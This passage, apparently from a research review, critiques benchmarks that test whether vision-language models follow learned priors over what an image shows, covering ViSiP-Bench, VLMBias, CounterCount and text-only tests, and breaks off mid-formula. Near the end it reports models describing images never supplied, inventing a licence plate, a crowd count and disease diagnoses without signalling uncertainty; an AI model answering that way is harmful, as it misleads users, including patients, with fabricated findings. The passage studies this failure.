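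The sentence also makes it less clear what ViLP measures. Without it, GPT-4o's text-only result on the ordinary items falls from 92.33% to 71.33%, so on about a fifth of the questions, GPT-4o took the canonical answer from the prompt rather than from what it had learned. When LLaVA repeats the answer in the sentence, it may be following supplied text as much as a language prior. The version without the sentence is therefore a cleaner test of language priors. But in that version, GPT-4o's first answer differed from the canonical one on 29% of the questions, which is a problem for a benchmark with one fixed prior per question.

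ViLP's three pictures never appear together, so a model cannot compare the cube-shaped ball with the round one. *Seeing What Is Actually There* describes an experiment in which models received an ordinary image and its altered version side by side. Accuracy often rose, but it barely changed for some models, and others gave the canonical answer more often. The lack of a reference picture therefore does not fully explain such errors.

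Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, reversed ViLP's design by keeping 540 pictures fixed and varying the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions about each picture, one of them from the picture alone, without seeing the original question. All eleven VLMs did worst on that one. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0%. Six open models scored only 5% to 9% on the original questions without the pictures, so the original wording can't have given away many answers. The questions written from the picture alone are probably just harder. Human reviewers also corrected 43% of Gemini's answers to them, compared with 12% to 22% for the other three kinds.

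### Asking each model before it sees the picture

ViSiP-Bench contains 4,500 pictures, each with one question and four answer choices. To build it, Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to list 200 common expectations in each of six categories, such as that water flows downward. For each expectation, the model then generated three rare but real situations, such as a magic show in which water appears to flow upward. The researchers searched the web for photographs of these situations. Where they found too few, they generated images with GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 in photorealistic, anime, oil painting and science fiction styles.

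Annotators wrote questions with four answer choices. One choice had to match the picture, and the other three had to be plausible to someone relying on common sense. The wording could not hint that anything was odd. Two reviewers checked each item, and a third person settled disagreements.

Each model then answers every question twice, once without the image (the "blank condition") and once with it. The prompt is the same both times and ends by asking the model to make its best guess if it cannot see the image. Ma and colleagues treat the model's answer in the blank condition as its prior.

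They calculate the prior adherence rate (PAR) from the items on which the blank answer is wrong:

PAR = items on which the model repeats its wrong blank answer / items on which its blank answer was wrong

Filtered accuracy uses the same items:

Filtered accuracy = items on which the model is right with the picture / items on which its blank answer was wrong

Suppose a model answers ten items as follows:

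| Items | Without the picture | With the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | right | right |
| 4 | wrong | right |
| 3 | wrong | the same wrong answer |
| 1 | wrong | a different wrong answer |

The two items in the top row drop out because the model did not need the picture to answer them. Of the other eight, the model repeats its wrong answer on three, so its PAR is 3/8, or 37.5%. Its filtered accuracy is 4/8, or 50%. Ordinary accuracy would be 6/10, or 60%. PAR and filtered accuracy do not have to add up to 100%, because a model can also switch to a different wrong answer.

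The third measure, visual information gain (VIG), shows how far the picture shifts a model's confidence in the right answer. If the model gives that answer a probability of p_B in the blank condition and p_V with the picture, then

VIG = ln[(p_V + ε) / (1 − p_V + ε)] − ln[(p_B + ε) / (1 − p_B + ε)]

Here ε is 0.0000001, which prevents division by zero. If the right answer's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.60, its odds go from 19 to 1 against to 3 to 2 in favour. The gain is ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.05/0.95) = 0.41 + 2.94 = 3.35. A gain of zero means the picture made no difference, and a negative gain means it made the right answer less likely.

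VIG detects changes that PAR misses, but a high value does not mean that the model answered correctly. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.0001 to 0.05, the gain is about 6.3, nearly twice the gain in the example above, but the model would almost certainly still choose a wrong answer. Models that give extreme probabilities can therefore have high average gains and still follow their priors. LLaVA-OneVision-72B repeated its blank answer more often than Qwen3.5-9B (59.5% versus 51.2%) but had a higher average VIG (7.74 versus 5.24). Ma and colleagues could calculate VIG only for open models, because it requires the probability of each answer.

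### Scores and categories

The table shows results for three proprietary models and, for comparison, one open model. All figures are percentages except the number of items each model answered correctly without the picture. The last six rows give PAR by category.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | 26.01 | 30.44 | 28.64 | 42.67 |
| Filtered accuracy | 69.94 | 65.87 | 68.00 | 51.29 |
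| Right without the picture (of 4,500) | 39 | 22 | 48 | 147 |
| Physical properties | 12.1 | 13.4 | 12.9 | 21.4 |
| Time and space | 11.9 | 19.4 | 18.1 | 32.1 |
| Science and mathematics | 35.2 | 36.1 | 38.2 | 54.2 |
| Customs and culture | 15.4 | 18.3 | 14.2 | 34.3 |
| Psychology | 14.2 | 19.1 | 13.4 | 29.1 |
| Function of objects | 25.1 | 24.3 | 27.1 | 43.4 |

GPT-5.5 had the lowest PAR of the 24 models, but it still repeated its wrong blank answer about a quarter of the time. Its filtered accuracy of 70% is not comparable to GPT-4o's 66% on ViLP, because the items are different and ViSiP-Bench offers four choices, while ViLP requires the model to produce the word itself.

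Most errors repeat the model's blank answer. GPT-5.5 was wrong on 30.06% of the filtered items and repeated its blank answer on 26.01%, which is 87% of its errors. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the share is about 89%. If the models had chosen at random among the three wrong options, the share would have been about a third. This is good evidence that the errors are not random, though a model that overlooked the unusual detail would also tend to repeat its blank answer.

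Science and mathematics had the highest PAR for every model. Physical properties had the lowest for nearly all of them, with GPT-5.5 a narrow exception. Ma and colleagues conclude that some types of prior are intrinsically more resistant to the picture than others. That's possible, but the pictures also differ between categories. In the example with the boy's sum, the model has to read a handwritten 110, which may be harder than seeing that an object has an odd colour. A model might also take a question about a sum as a request for the correct result. ViSiP-Bench doesn't separately test whether models can see the relevant detail, so its scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

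The category figures are also inconsistent with the overall ones. The smallest LLaVA-OneVision model has a PAR 14 to 15 points higher than InternVL3.5-2B's in every category, so its overall PAR should be higher by about the same amount, but the reported gap is 20.6 points. Filtering removes different items for each model, but it removed only 381 and 182 of the 4,500, too few to explain the difference. The order of the categories is probably right because it is so consistent across models, but the exact percentages may be unreliable.

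### The case against fixed priors

Ma and colleagues make three objections to earlier benchmarks, one of which is that models do not share the same priors. They compared the answers six models gave without the image and found agreement below 80%. So when a researcher decides in advance that "sphere" is the prior answer, some models may have a different prior.

A count of canonical answers, such as the bias rate, misses errors that follow a model's own prior when that prior differs from the canonical answer. Accuracy is less affected, and is misleading mainly when the unusual answer happens to be the model's prior, because the model is then right without using the picture. On ViSiP-Bench, this was rare for the strongest models, so filtering out such items hardly changes their accuracy. Even if GPT-5.5 answered all 39 of its filtered items correctly with the picture, including them would raise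 its accuracy only from 69.9% to 70.2%. For the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model, the same calculation gives a larger rise, from 21.5% to 28.1%.

Their second objection is that models can answer over 15% of the items in existing benchmarks correctly without any image. Ma and colleagues trace these answers to three sources:

- Chance: Qwen3-VL-2B gave each of four dates for the vernal equinox a probability between 21% and 28% and happened to pick the right one.
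- Poor wording: a question about what is unusual about a rose's colour steers the model away from "red".
- An unusual prior: Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered that dolphins are pink before it saw the picture of a pink one.

Random guessing gets 25% of four-choice questions right, so the 15% figure is less damaging than it sounds. It also doesn't apply equally to every benchmark. Without the picture, GPT-4o got none of ViLP's counterfactual items right, where the model has to supply the word itself.

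Ma and colleagues also object to impossible scenes, which they say mix perception with reasoning about the impossible. One of ViLP's examples supports this objection. A picture shows the Eiffel Tower in Beijing, and the question asks which city the tower is in. One model wrote that some of the buildings resembled those at Tiananmen Square, but concluded that the city must be Paris because the Eiffel Tower is only there. It apparently detected the evidence for Beijing but did not accept the scene. It is hard to say whether that is a failure of vision, an excessive prior or a defensible reading of the question. A photograph of a black swan avoids this difficulty because black swans exist. However, people scored 98% on ViLP, so impossible scenes did not stop them from understanding the questions as intended.

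Ma and colleagues classify VLind-Bench as a test with fixed priors that relies on accuracy alone. This is not entirely fair, because Lee and colleagues count an item towards a model's language prior score only if that model has passed a knowledge test on the same two statements. If a model does not accept that the Statue of Liberty holds a torch, for example, the item is excluded for that model. But the knowledge test includes an ordinary picture and an instruction to use common sense, so it does not show how the model would have answered the final question with no picture, which is what PAR requires.

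### Whether a blank answer is a prior

PAR depends on the assumption that a model's blank answer reflects something it has learned. But a model that has to choose one of four options will choose one even if nothing it has learned favors any of them. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that many of the scores models kept without images came from constant answers that happened to match common labels, and that multiple choice lets models exploit the position of the answers. If a model picks A whenever it is unsure, it will pick A with and without the picture, and PAR will count this as adherence to a prior.

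The number of filtered items shows that this cannot be the main explanation for the strongest models. If GPT-5.5 had guessed at random on every item, it would have got about 1,125 right without the picture, but it got only 39 right. Since a quarter of random guesses are right, it can have guessed at random on only about 156 items, or 3.5%. For the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model, which got 381 right, the same calculation allows random guessing on up to a third of the benchmark.

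A model could still be guessing in a more limited way. Three of the four options are meant to be plausible and the right one is meant to be unexpected, so a model could reject the unexpected option and choose arbitrarily among the others. Its blank answer would then almost always be wrong without reflecting a firm belief. Ma and colleagues could have detected this with a threshold they used on earlier benchmarks, where they attributed a right answer to chance if no option had a probability of at least 65%. They do not apply this threshold to the wrong blank answers that go into PAR, so an answer with a probability of 30% counts as much as one with 99%. They could report PAR for confident blank answers alone for open models, and repeat each blank question with the options in a different order for proprietary ones.

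The wording of the prompt may also affect the blank answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave models visual questions without the images. The models were markedly less accurate when told to guess than when the prompt did not mention that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues suggest that models answer more conservatively when explicitly asked to guess. ViSiP-Bench's prompt refers to "this picture" and then asks for a guess if there is none, so it could produce either kind of answer. Using the same prompt in both conditions keeps the comparison fair, but another prompt might have given different priors and a different PAR.

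A repeated answer also does not show why the model repeated it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares answers with and without the image in a similar way, and treats the result only as a behavioural proxy for reliance on text, which is not directly visible in a model's output. PAR has the same limit because it counts details the model failed to see together with details it saw but disregarded. VLind-Bench includes a perception test, though an easy one, and ViSiP-Bench relies on human reviewers to make sure the pictures are clear.

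Ma and colleagues report no human score that would show how well this review worked. If people got 10% of the questions wrong, about a third of GPT-5.5's errors could come from unclear items. They also do not report what share of the images is generated, or separate scores for photographs and generated images. They mixed sources and styles so that no single one would bias the results, and evidence from ViLP suggests that style alone has a small effect. When Luo and colleagues redrew a small part of that benchmark in a more realistic style, the Scores of four models fell by between 0 and 4.4 points. Image generators also tend to revert to the ordinary version of an object. If reviewers miss such a picture, a model that describes it correctly will be counted as following its prior.

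## Counting the parts of altered animals, logos and flags

The statements in VLind-Bench and the answer choices in ViSiP-Bench include the expected answer, so a model that picks it may be relying on the wording as much as on its own knowledge. Vo and colleagues avoid this by asking neutral counting questions. For example, they show a model a chicken with three legs and ask, "How many legs does this animal have?"

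Counts are also easy to score. For the three-legged chicken, "three" is correct, "two" is the canonical answer, and any other number is a different kind of error. The bias rate is the share of answers that match the canonical one. If a model is shown ten five-legged dogs and answers "four" six times, "five" three times and "six" once, its accuracy is 30% and its bias rate is 60%.

### VLMBias and its seven domains

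The VLMBias benchmark contains 464 distinct pictures, each in three sizes. For the animals, the image generator in Gemini 2.0 Flash drew well-known species from the side and added one leg to each. The researchers kept 91 pictures in which the extra leg was clear, 23 of birds and 68 of mammals. GPT-4o drew the altered logos, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes. Code produced the pictures in the other five domains.

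The logos appear on athletes' shoes and on cars. In an early trial, OpenAI's o4-mini correctly counted four Adidas stripes on a plain white background, so Vo and colleagues added familiar settings to make the task harder. That is a reasonable way to look for a weakness, but it means the scores don't measure how often models miscount in ordinary use.

Each picture comes with three questions. For a five-legged puma, they are:

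- "How many legs does this animal have?"
- "Count the legs of this animal."
- "Is this an animal with 4 legs?"

The main results use only the first two. Vo and colleagues first used 66 unaltered pictures to check that the models knew the subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all scored 100%. On the main benchmark, their average accuracy was 17.05% and their average bias rate was 75.70%. The table gives the averages for each domain in percent. The last column is 100 minus the other two.

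| Domain | Alteration | Pictures | Accuracy | Bias rate | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 91 | 2.12 | 94.14 | 3.74 |
| Logos | One or two extra stripes, circles, points or prongs | 69 | 6.13 | 92.99 | 0.88 |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 40 | 9.25 | 88.92 | 1.83 |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 48 | 26.25 | 67.92 | 5.83 |
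| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 28 | 2.26 | 93.45 | 4.29 |
| Optical illusions | Lines or circles that really do differ (half the pictures) | 132 | 50.87 | 49.05 | 0.08 |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 56 | 22.44 | 43.45 | 34.11 |

The illusions do not fit well with the rest because half of them are unaltered originals, in which two circles or lines look different but are equal. The models got 78.02% of these right and only 23.74% of the altered ones. Including only the altered illusions would lower the average from 17.05% to about 13%.

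The illusion questions are also yes/no questions, such as "Are the two red circles equal in size?", and "yes" is the well-known answer to all of them. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" for 92% of the originals and 95% of the altered versions. It may have memorized the illusions, or it may tend to answer "yes". Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "no" more often, so it scored higher on the altered illusions (65.91%) than on the originals (42.68%).

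The third question has the same weakness, so the counting questions are much better evidence. The models scored 100% on the original pictures, where the right answer is always "yes", and 25.11% on the altered ones, where it is always "no". Some of the "no" answers are also debatable. A person might reasonably say yes when asked whether the logos on a pair of four-striped shoes are Adidas logos.

In the patterned grids, the number of dots or tally marks rises steadily from the edge towards the middle, except in one cell, whose marks the model has to count. Vo and colleagues invented the grids, so no model could have learned the expected number in training. They treat the number that would fit the pattern as the canonical answer, so the bias rate can also measure how strongly a model follows a pattern within the picture. Models gave that number 43% of the time. Another 34% of the answers were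 other wrong numbers, which suggests that the models had trouble locating the cell or counting its marks.

Vo and colleagues also tested 78 people on the animals. Each person saw ten pictures, half of them altered, for a fixed time and then chose an answer. Accuracy on the altered animals was 50% after 0.2 seconds, 70% after half a second, 83% after one second and 94% after two. (The paper's conclusion gives the range as about 45% to 96%.) People can see the extra legs, but they were not tested on the small emblems on cars or the lines of a Go board, where they might also make mistakes.

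### Newer models on VLMBias

Vo and colleagues later added two models from 2025. Grok 4 scored 17.71%, about the same as the original five. GPT-5 scored 30.72%, largely because it correctly answered 84.72% of the questions about chess and xiangqi pieces. It scored only 4.76% on the animals.

*Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several versions of Qwen3-VL, on four of the counting domains. Their average accuracy was 3.6% for animals, 13.9% for logos, 25.9% for flags and 11.4% for game boards, with an overall bias rate of 76.7%. On average, they were more accurate than the original five models in every domain, but only slightly for animals. These averages are weak evidence about the best models, because ten of the 14 are open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters.

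### CounterCount and CDH-Bench

Most VLMBias edits change a count by one, and some of the counts are large. *CounterCount* uses mostly small counts, and its edits vary in size. It consists of 554 pairs of pictures of 379 subjects, including geckos, cars and Mount Fuji. The researchers used the image generator Nano Banana to make an ordinary picture of each subject and then to change the number of one part, keeping the rest of the picture as similar as possible. For example, a parrot has four legs instead of two, a cottage has three chimneys instead of one, and a gecko has one leg instead of four. The researchers checked every pair by hand and regenerated the ones that failed.

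In the main test, models choose among four numbers, which always include the correct count and the canonical count. A program picks the other two by rule. For example, the options for a parrot with four legs are two, three, four and five. In a second test, models complete a sentence such as "The parrot has" without seeing any options.

The 16 models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. They gave the canonical answer for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong answer for 11.4%, so 77% of their errors were canonical. If the errors were random, about a third would be. Without answer options, the models averaged 90.9% on the ordinary pictures and 46.8% on the altered ones, and still gave the canonical answer for 39.3% of the altered pictures, so the options did not cause the canonical answers.

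Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones. Two open models did better on the altered pictures, Gemma 4 31B with 64.6% and Qwen3.8 27B with 62.1%. The researchers turned reasoning off for all models in the main runs and limited each response to 128 tokens, so these scores reflect immediate answers. They tested reasoning only on four open models, so the study doesn't show how well Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna would count if they could reason first. A lack of reasoning doesn't explain the low VLMBias scores, because o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro could all reason in that test.

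A majority vote among 25 people was correct on 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. All 25 had passed a screening test that included altered pictures. A single person without that preparation would probably do somewhat worse. Still, the small difference between the two scores is good evidence that the altered pictures are clear. The scores cover all 17 categories of subject, unlike the human study for VLMBias.

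Models got 82% of the altered buildings right and 78% of the flags and food, but only 29% of the mythical creatures and 20% of the insects and other crawling animals. The prior is probably weaker for some subjects, since a cottage with three chimneys is unusual but possible. Insects and spiders also have more legs to count, so the ranking partly reflects how many parts there were to count.

A third benchmark, *CDH-Bench* (2026), also pairs ordinary pictures with altered ones. According to *CounterCount*, it has 300 pairs, uses multiple-choice and yes/no questions, and treats counting as one of three types of anomaly. *CDH-Bench* reports that leading VLMs did much worse on the altered pictures and often gave the commonsense answer. Its broader scope suggests that the problem isn't limited to counting. But *CounterCount* describes some of *CDH-Bench*'s pictures as ambiguous, and lower accuracy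 on ambiguous pictures is weak evidence that a model is relying on a prior.

### Miscounts that look like priors

A model can get the originals right without counting, so perfect scores on them don't show that it can count. Its errors on the altered pictures could come from poor counting rather than from its knowledge overriding the image.

In one small test where prior knowledge could not help, Vo and colleagues asked a small version of LLaVA-OneVision to tell pictures of four rectangles from pictures of five. It was right 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On four-legged and five-legged animals, it scored 49.7% and almost always answered "four". Familiar subjects lowered its accuracy, but it could barely count rectangles either. A similar test of the larger models, with the same numbers of unfamiliar objects, would show how much of their error comes from poor counting.

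A model that counts poorly can also have a high bias rate. Almost every edit in VLMBias changes the count by one, and every altered animal has an extra leg. A model that misses one leg of a five-legged dog therefore answers "four", the same answer it would give if it relied on prior knowledge of dogs instead of the image. Models are more likely to miss a leg than to count one twice, because legs overlap and hide one another.

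Other VLMBias results show that this cannot be the whole explanation. Half of the game-board edits add a row or column, and half remove one. A model that always counted one too few would give the canonical answer only when a row or column had been added, and a model that always counted one too many would give it only when one had been removed. Either habit could produce a bias rate of at most 50%, and so could errors of one in random directions. The actual rate was 93.45%. For flags, where half of the edits also add something and half remove something, it was 88.92%. The errors therefore lean towards the canonical number whether the edit added or removed something.

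The altered Maserati logo has five prongs instead of three, so a miscount by one gives "four" or "six". Vo and colleagues do not report a separate bias rate for this logo, but it makes up over a fifth of the logo pictures. Fewer than 1% of all answers about logos matched neither the altered logo nor the original. Even if all of those answers were about the Maserati logo, well over 90% of the answers for that logo must have been "three".

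The errors are also consistent across runs. When Vo and colleagues ran the benchmark five times with o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 93% of the models' answers matched their most common answer to the same question. Random errors would vary more, but a model that missed the same leg every time would also give consistent answers.

*CounterCount* tests the near-miss explanation more directly because its edits differ in size. A model that misses one leg on a four-legged parrot would answer "three", so it takes a larger mistake to reach the canonical "two". If near misses explained the canonical answers, the bias rate should be close to zero for edits of two or more parts. The bias rate was between 22% and 36% when edits added parts, depending on the size of the edit, and between 64% and 67% when they removed parts. Near misses may account for some errors on edits of one part, but they cannot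 explain rates this high for larger edits.

The animal pictures in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* show between one and five legs, so many slight miscounts can be distinguished from answers that give the animal's usual number of legs. VLMBias would benefit from a similar range, especially for its animals.

### Why missing parts go unnoticed more often

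The difference between added and removed parts is one of the largest effects in *CounterCount*. The paper suggests that missing parts are easier to overlook, so models fill them in from what they already know. This is plausible, because a model can detect an extra tail directly but has to check where an ear should be to notice that it is missing.

The answer options may exaggerate the gap, however. When an animal has lost one of its two ears, the rule for choosing options gives one, two, three and four. The right answer is one, so a model that is off by one can only answer "two", the canonical count. When an animal has two tails instead of one, the options are the same, but a model that is off by one can answer either "one" or "three". The same problem arises when the edit removes a subject's only horn or tail, because the right answer is zero and no count is lower. The researchers could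 check this by comparing added and removed parts in the test without options, but they give that breakdown only for the multiple-choice test.

The question may also be less clear when a part is missing. "How many legs does this dog have?" is about the dog, not just its visible legs, so a model that answers "four" when only three are visible could be sensibly assuming that the fourth is hidden behind another. But people who saw the same pictures and questions almost always gave the intended answer, so this ambiguity can't excuse most of the errors.

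### Large counts and missed details

Accuracy on the altered pictures in *CounterCount* fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. On the ordinary pictures, accuracy stayed between 76% and 100%, with no such decline. The researchers take this as support for keeping most counts small, since earlier studies found that VLMs count less accurately as the number of objects grows. It also means that some of the 42-point drop between ordinary and altered pictures comes from weak counting, because models can recall that a spider has eight legs but have to count them when it has seven.

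Results from the two benchmarks suggest that accuracy on altered flags depends a lot on how many parts there are to count. VLMBias adds or removes one star or stripe on flags that have at least three stars or five stripes, and its five models got 9% of the flags right. In *CounterCount*, a typical edit gives the Japanese flag two red circles instead of one, and the models got 78% right. The models in the second study are newer, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A statement like "VLMs fail on altered flags" is therefore not very informative without the counts.

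Yet large counts cannot explain the worst results. The models in VLMBias did far worse on animals with three or five legs than on chess and xiangqi boards, where the correct answer to half of the questions is 31 pieces.

It is unclear whether the models detect the altered part at all. *CounterCount* argues that errors from poor counting would be spread over different numbers, so a concentration on the canonical number means that models favour knowledge over visual evidence. The human results from VLMBias show a problem with this argument. After seeing an altered animal for 0.2 seconds, people got half of the answers wrong, and more than two-thirds of those wrong answers were canonical, close to the 77% for models in *CounterCount*. These people saw too little and filled in the rest, rather than counting five legs and then deciding that four was more likely. With two seconds to look, such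 errors became rare.

Models could be in a similar position, and some VLMBias results fit this account. The five models got 17.57% of the shoe logos right but only 0.44% of the car logos, which are usually much smaller in the picture. They also did slightly worse on birds than on mammals, and Vo and colleagues suggest that thin legs are harder to detect.

Enlarging the pictures raised average accuracy only from 15.43% at the smallest size to 18.28% at the largest. For the logos and animals, though, the researchers rescaled the same generated pictures, so the larger versions did not necessarily contain more detail.

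In another experiment, Vo and colleagues put each altered animal next to the original and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The correct answer was always "no", but the five models gave it for only 12% of the pairs. The score alone does not show whether the models missed the extra leg, recalled the usual number for both animals, or preferred to answer "yes".

Moondream-2B, a small VLM trained to point at the objects it counts, answered correctly for 74% of the altered animals, which is some evidence that a VLM can extract the number of legs from these pictures. Researchers on both benchmarks also examined the internal states or attention of a few open models, which provides more direct evidence on this question than any count of wrong answers.

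### Whether the prior comes from words

The term "language prior" suggests that words cause models to give the canonical answers. The researchers tested this by changing how the question or picture names the subject.

Vo and colleagues added a strip with the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above each picture. Accuracy fell for all five models, by 2.7 to 6.6 percentage points, and the average dropped from 17.05% to 12.56%. They also put names into the questions, changing "the left shoe" to "the left Nike shoe", which lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy by 2.4 points and o4-mini's by 7.1 points. More than half of the average loss came from the chess and xiangqi pieces, where o4-mini fell from 44% to 16%. Naming the species changed nothing for animals, but the two models already got almost all of those questions wrong.

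*CounterCount* tested the same idea in the other direction by replacing the subject's name in each question with a general word, so that "this parrot" became "this animal". Accuracy and bias rate hardly changed, whether or not the questions included answer options. The paper concludes that the knowledge does not come from language alone and must come from the visual side.

That conclusion is too strong. The experiment shows that the model can answer "two legs" without the word "parrot", because it can recognise the parrot in the picture. It does not show whether the model learned from text or from photographs that parrots have two legs.

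The two naming experiments are compatible, because a name can matter when the picture leaves some doubt about the subject but adds little when the model recognises the subject anyway. The high accuracy on ordinary pictures suggests that most subjects in *CounterCount* are easy to recognise. An altered flag or a small car emblem may be harder to recognise, so the name gives the model another cue to recall the usual number.

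The VLMBias animals show that the models use the picture to choose their prior. The question "How many legs does this animal have?" is the same for birds and mammals, but the canonical answer is two for birds and four for mammals. Birds make up only a quarter of the pictures, and 94% of all answers were canonical, so at least three-quarters of the answers for birds must have been "two". The models could not have got that from the question, so they must have recognised the birds in the pictures and then given the number of legs that birds usually have.

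The prior adherence rate from ViSiP-Bench does not capture this process. Without a picture, a model would probably guess that "this animal" has four legs. If it then saw a three-legged heron and answered "two", the rate would not count the error because the answer had changed, even though "two" plainly comes from knowledge about herons. Text-only tests miss priors that depend on recognising something in the image, and counting questions with neutral wording are a good way to find these priors.

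### Removing the familiar surroundings

If models give the canonical answer because they recognise the subject, making it harder to recognise should improve accuracy. Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their pictures, using a segmentation tool to cut animals and logos out of the photographs and code to strip or redraw the surroundings in the other domains. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12%.

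This is the largest effect of any of the picture changes, and Vo and colleagues conclude that the background leads models to give the biased answer. But the models often counted badly even without the background. Roughly half of the lost canonical answers became correct ones and the rest became different mistakes, so the share of answers that were wrong but not canonical rose from about 7% to about 27%. For o4-mini, the bias rate fell by 45 points, while accuracy rose by only 12.

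Removing the background also makes counting easier, as Alam points out. The model no longer has to find the logo on a car or separate a leg from the grass behind it. Some of the 21 points may therefore come from the simpler picture and have nothing to do with priors.

The blurring experiment in *CounterCount* controls for this better. It kept the counted parts sharp and in place, and blurred everything else, including the rest of the subject. Average accuracy across the 16 models rose by 4.3 points and the bias rate fell by 4.8. The effect is much smaller than in VLMBias, and it has two possible causes. Blurring makes the parrot harder to recognise, but it also shows the model where to look, because the legs are the only sharp things in the picture. Blurring the same amount of the picture while leaving the subject recognisable would help separate these causes.

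Recognition may matter despite the weak effect. A leg or a feather is often enough to identify a bird, as the researchers note, so the blurred pictures may still have triggered the prior.

Alam turned the VLMBias pictures upside down, which makes them less familiar without removing anything. In the four domains tested, this raised average accuracy only from 11.6% to 13.3%. Changing the question instead, to tell models to count the visible legs but report them as "ITEMs", raised accuracy slightly more, to 15.0%. Both changes together raised it to 20.7% and lowered the bias rate from 76.7% to 58.9%. All 14 models improved. For animals, the combination raised accuracy from 3.6% to 22.2%.

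The combined gain of 9.1 points is larger than the sum of the two separate gains, 5.1 points. One possible explanation is that the picture and the wording are each enough to cue the canonical answer, so removing one leaves the other in place. That would also help explain why replacing "parrot" with "animal" had no effect in *CounterCount*, where the parrot was still easy to recognise. However, the new question also mentions "visible" legs, which the original did not, and that word alone may lead a model to look more carefully.

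## Asking visual questions without the image

In a text-only test, a VLM gets a benchmark's questions and answer options with the images removed or blanked out. If it still answers correctly, it may know the fact, find the answer in the wording, rule out implausible options, remember the question from its training data or guess well. The score shows how much of the benchmark the model can answer in any of these ways. It should be very low for questions about altered animals and logos, because the usual answer is wrong. Most benchmarks use ordinary pictures, so the score can be high.

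### Selecting questions that need the image

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) gives two examples of benchmark questions that can be answered without the image. "What is the capital of Nebraska?" requires general knowledge rather than a map, and "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" contains its own answer. The researchers gave the questions from several popular benchmarks to eight language models that cannot process images. In ScienceQA, a science benchmark, 57.2% of the questions were answered correctly by at least six of the eight models, as were 46.2% of those in AI2D, which is about diagrams.

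The researchers then built MMStar, a benchmark meant to contain only questions that need the image. From a pool of 22,401 existing questions, they kept the 11,607 that no more than two of the eight language models had answered correctly. Three experts reviewed these and chose 1,500. None of 22 language models scored above 26.4% on MMStar, where random choice scores 24.6%. Eight of the 22 had been used to filter the questions, so their low scores were expected, but none of the other 14 did much better than chance either.

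The paper also introduced two measures:

- Multi-modal gain = a VLM's score with images − its score without them
- Multi-modal leakage = a VLM's score without images − the score of the language model it was built from (or zero, if that is negative)

Leakage is supposed to show how much a VLM's score comes from test questions it saw during its training on images. Sphinx-X-MoE, for example, scored 43.6% without images on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, and only 44.8% with them. Its language model scored 25.7%, so its leakage, the difference between the two scores without images, was 17.9 points. However, the language model's score rose to 35.1% when the researchers first showed it two solved examples. More than half of the 17.9 points may therefore come from learning how to format an answer.

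Refusals distort the gain in a similar way. GPT-4V scored 57.1% on MMStar with images, and its gain of 43.6 points implies a score of 13.5% without them, about half of what guessing would give. Part of the gain probably comes from GPT-4V refusing to answer when it has no image.

Some benchmark designers now routinely run the text-only test. For the benchmark on Polish language and culture in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) rewrote or removed questions that models could answer without the image.

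### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Asadi and colleagues used Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended visual questions in 20 categories, to test how often models point out that an image is missing. They sent questions such as "What is the license plate number shown?" with no image and no further instructions. They call an answer a "mirage" if it describes the missing image without any sign of uncertainty.

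When given no image, GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants answered as if they had seen one in more than 60% of cases on average. For most of them, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% when the prompt also told them to rely on the visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations. Asked about a licence plate, Gemini-3-Pro gave the number BYR 3342 and said it was from Texas. It also said there were exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

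These rates depend on a GPT-5 judge, which classified an answer as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. But *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rates, from 57.3% to 75.0%, for 14 VLMs on 19,004 samples from ten domains.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, 200 times each without supplying the images. Diagnoses of disease, including heart attacks and skin cancer, outnumbered normal findings and refusals. The prompt asked for a final diagnosis and stated that one image was attached, because software often adds such a line. The experiment therefore simulates a failed upload inside a larger system reasonably well, but it is less representative of a patient who forgets to attach a photograph. In ordinary chat interfaces,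 models detected the missing image more often, unless the prompt mentioned an attachment.

### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues also measured how many benchmark questions models answer correctly in this state. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Gemini (2.5-Pro and 3-Pro) on six benchmarks. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME cover general subjects, while VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions) are medical or biological. For each model and benchmark, they calculated

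Mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

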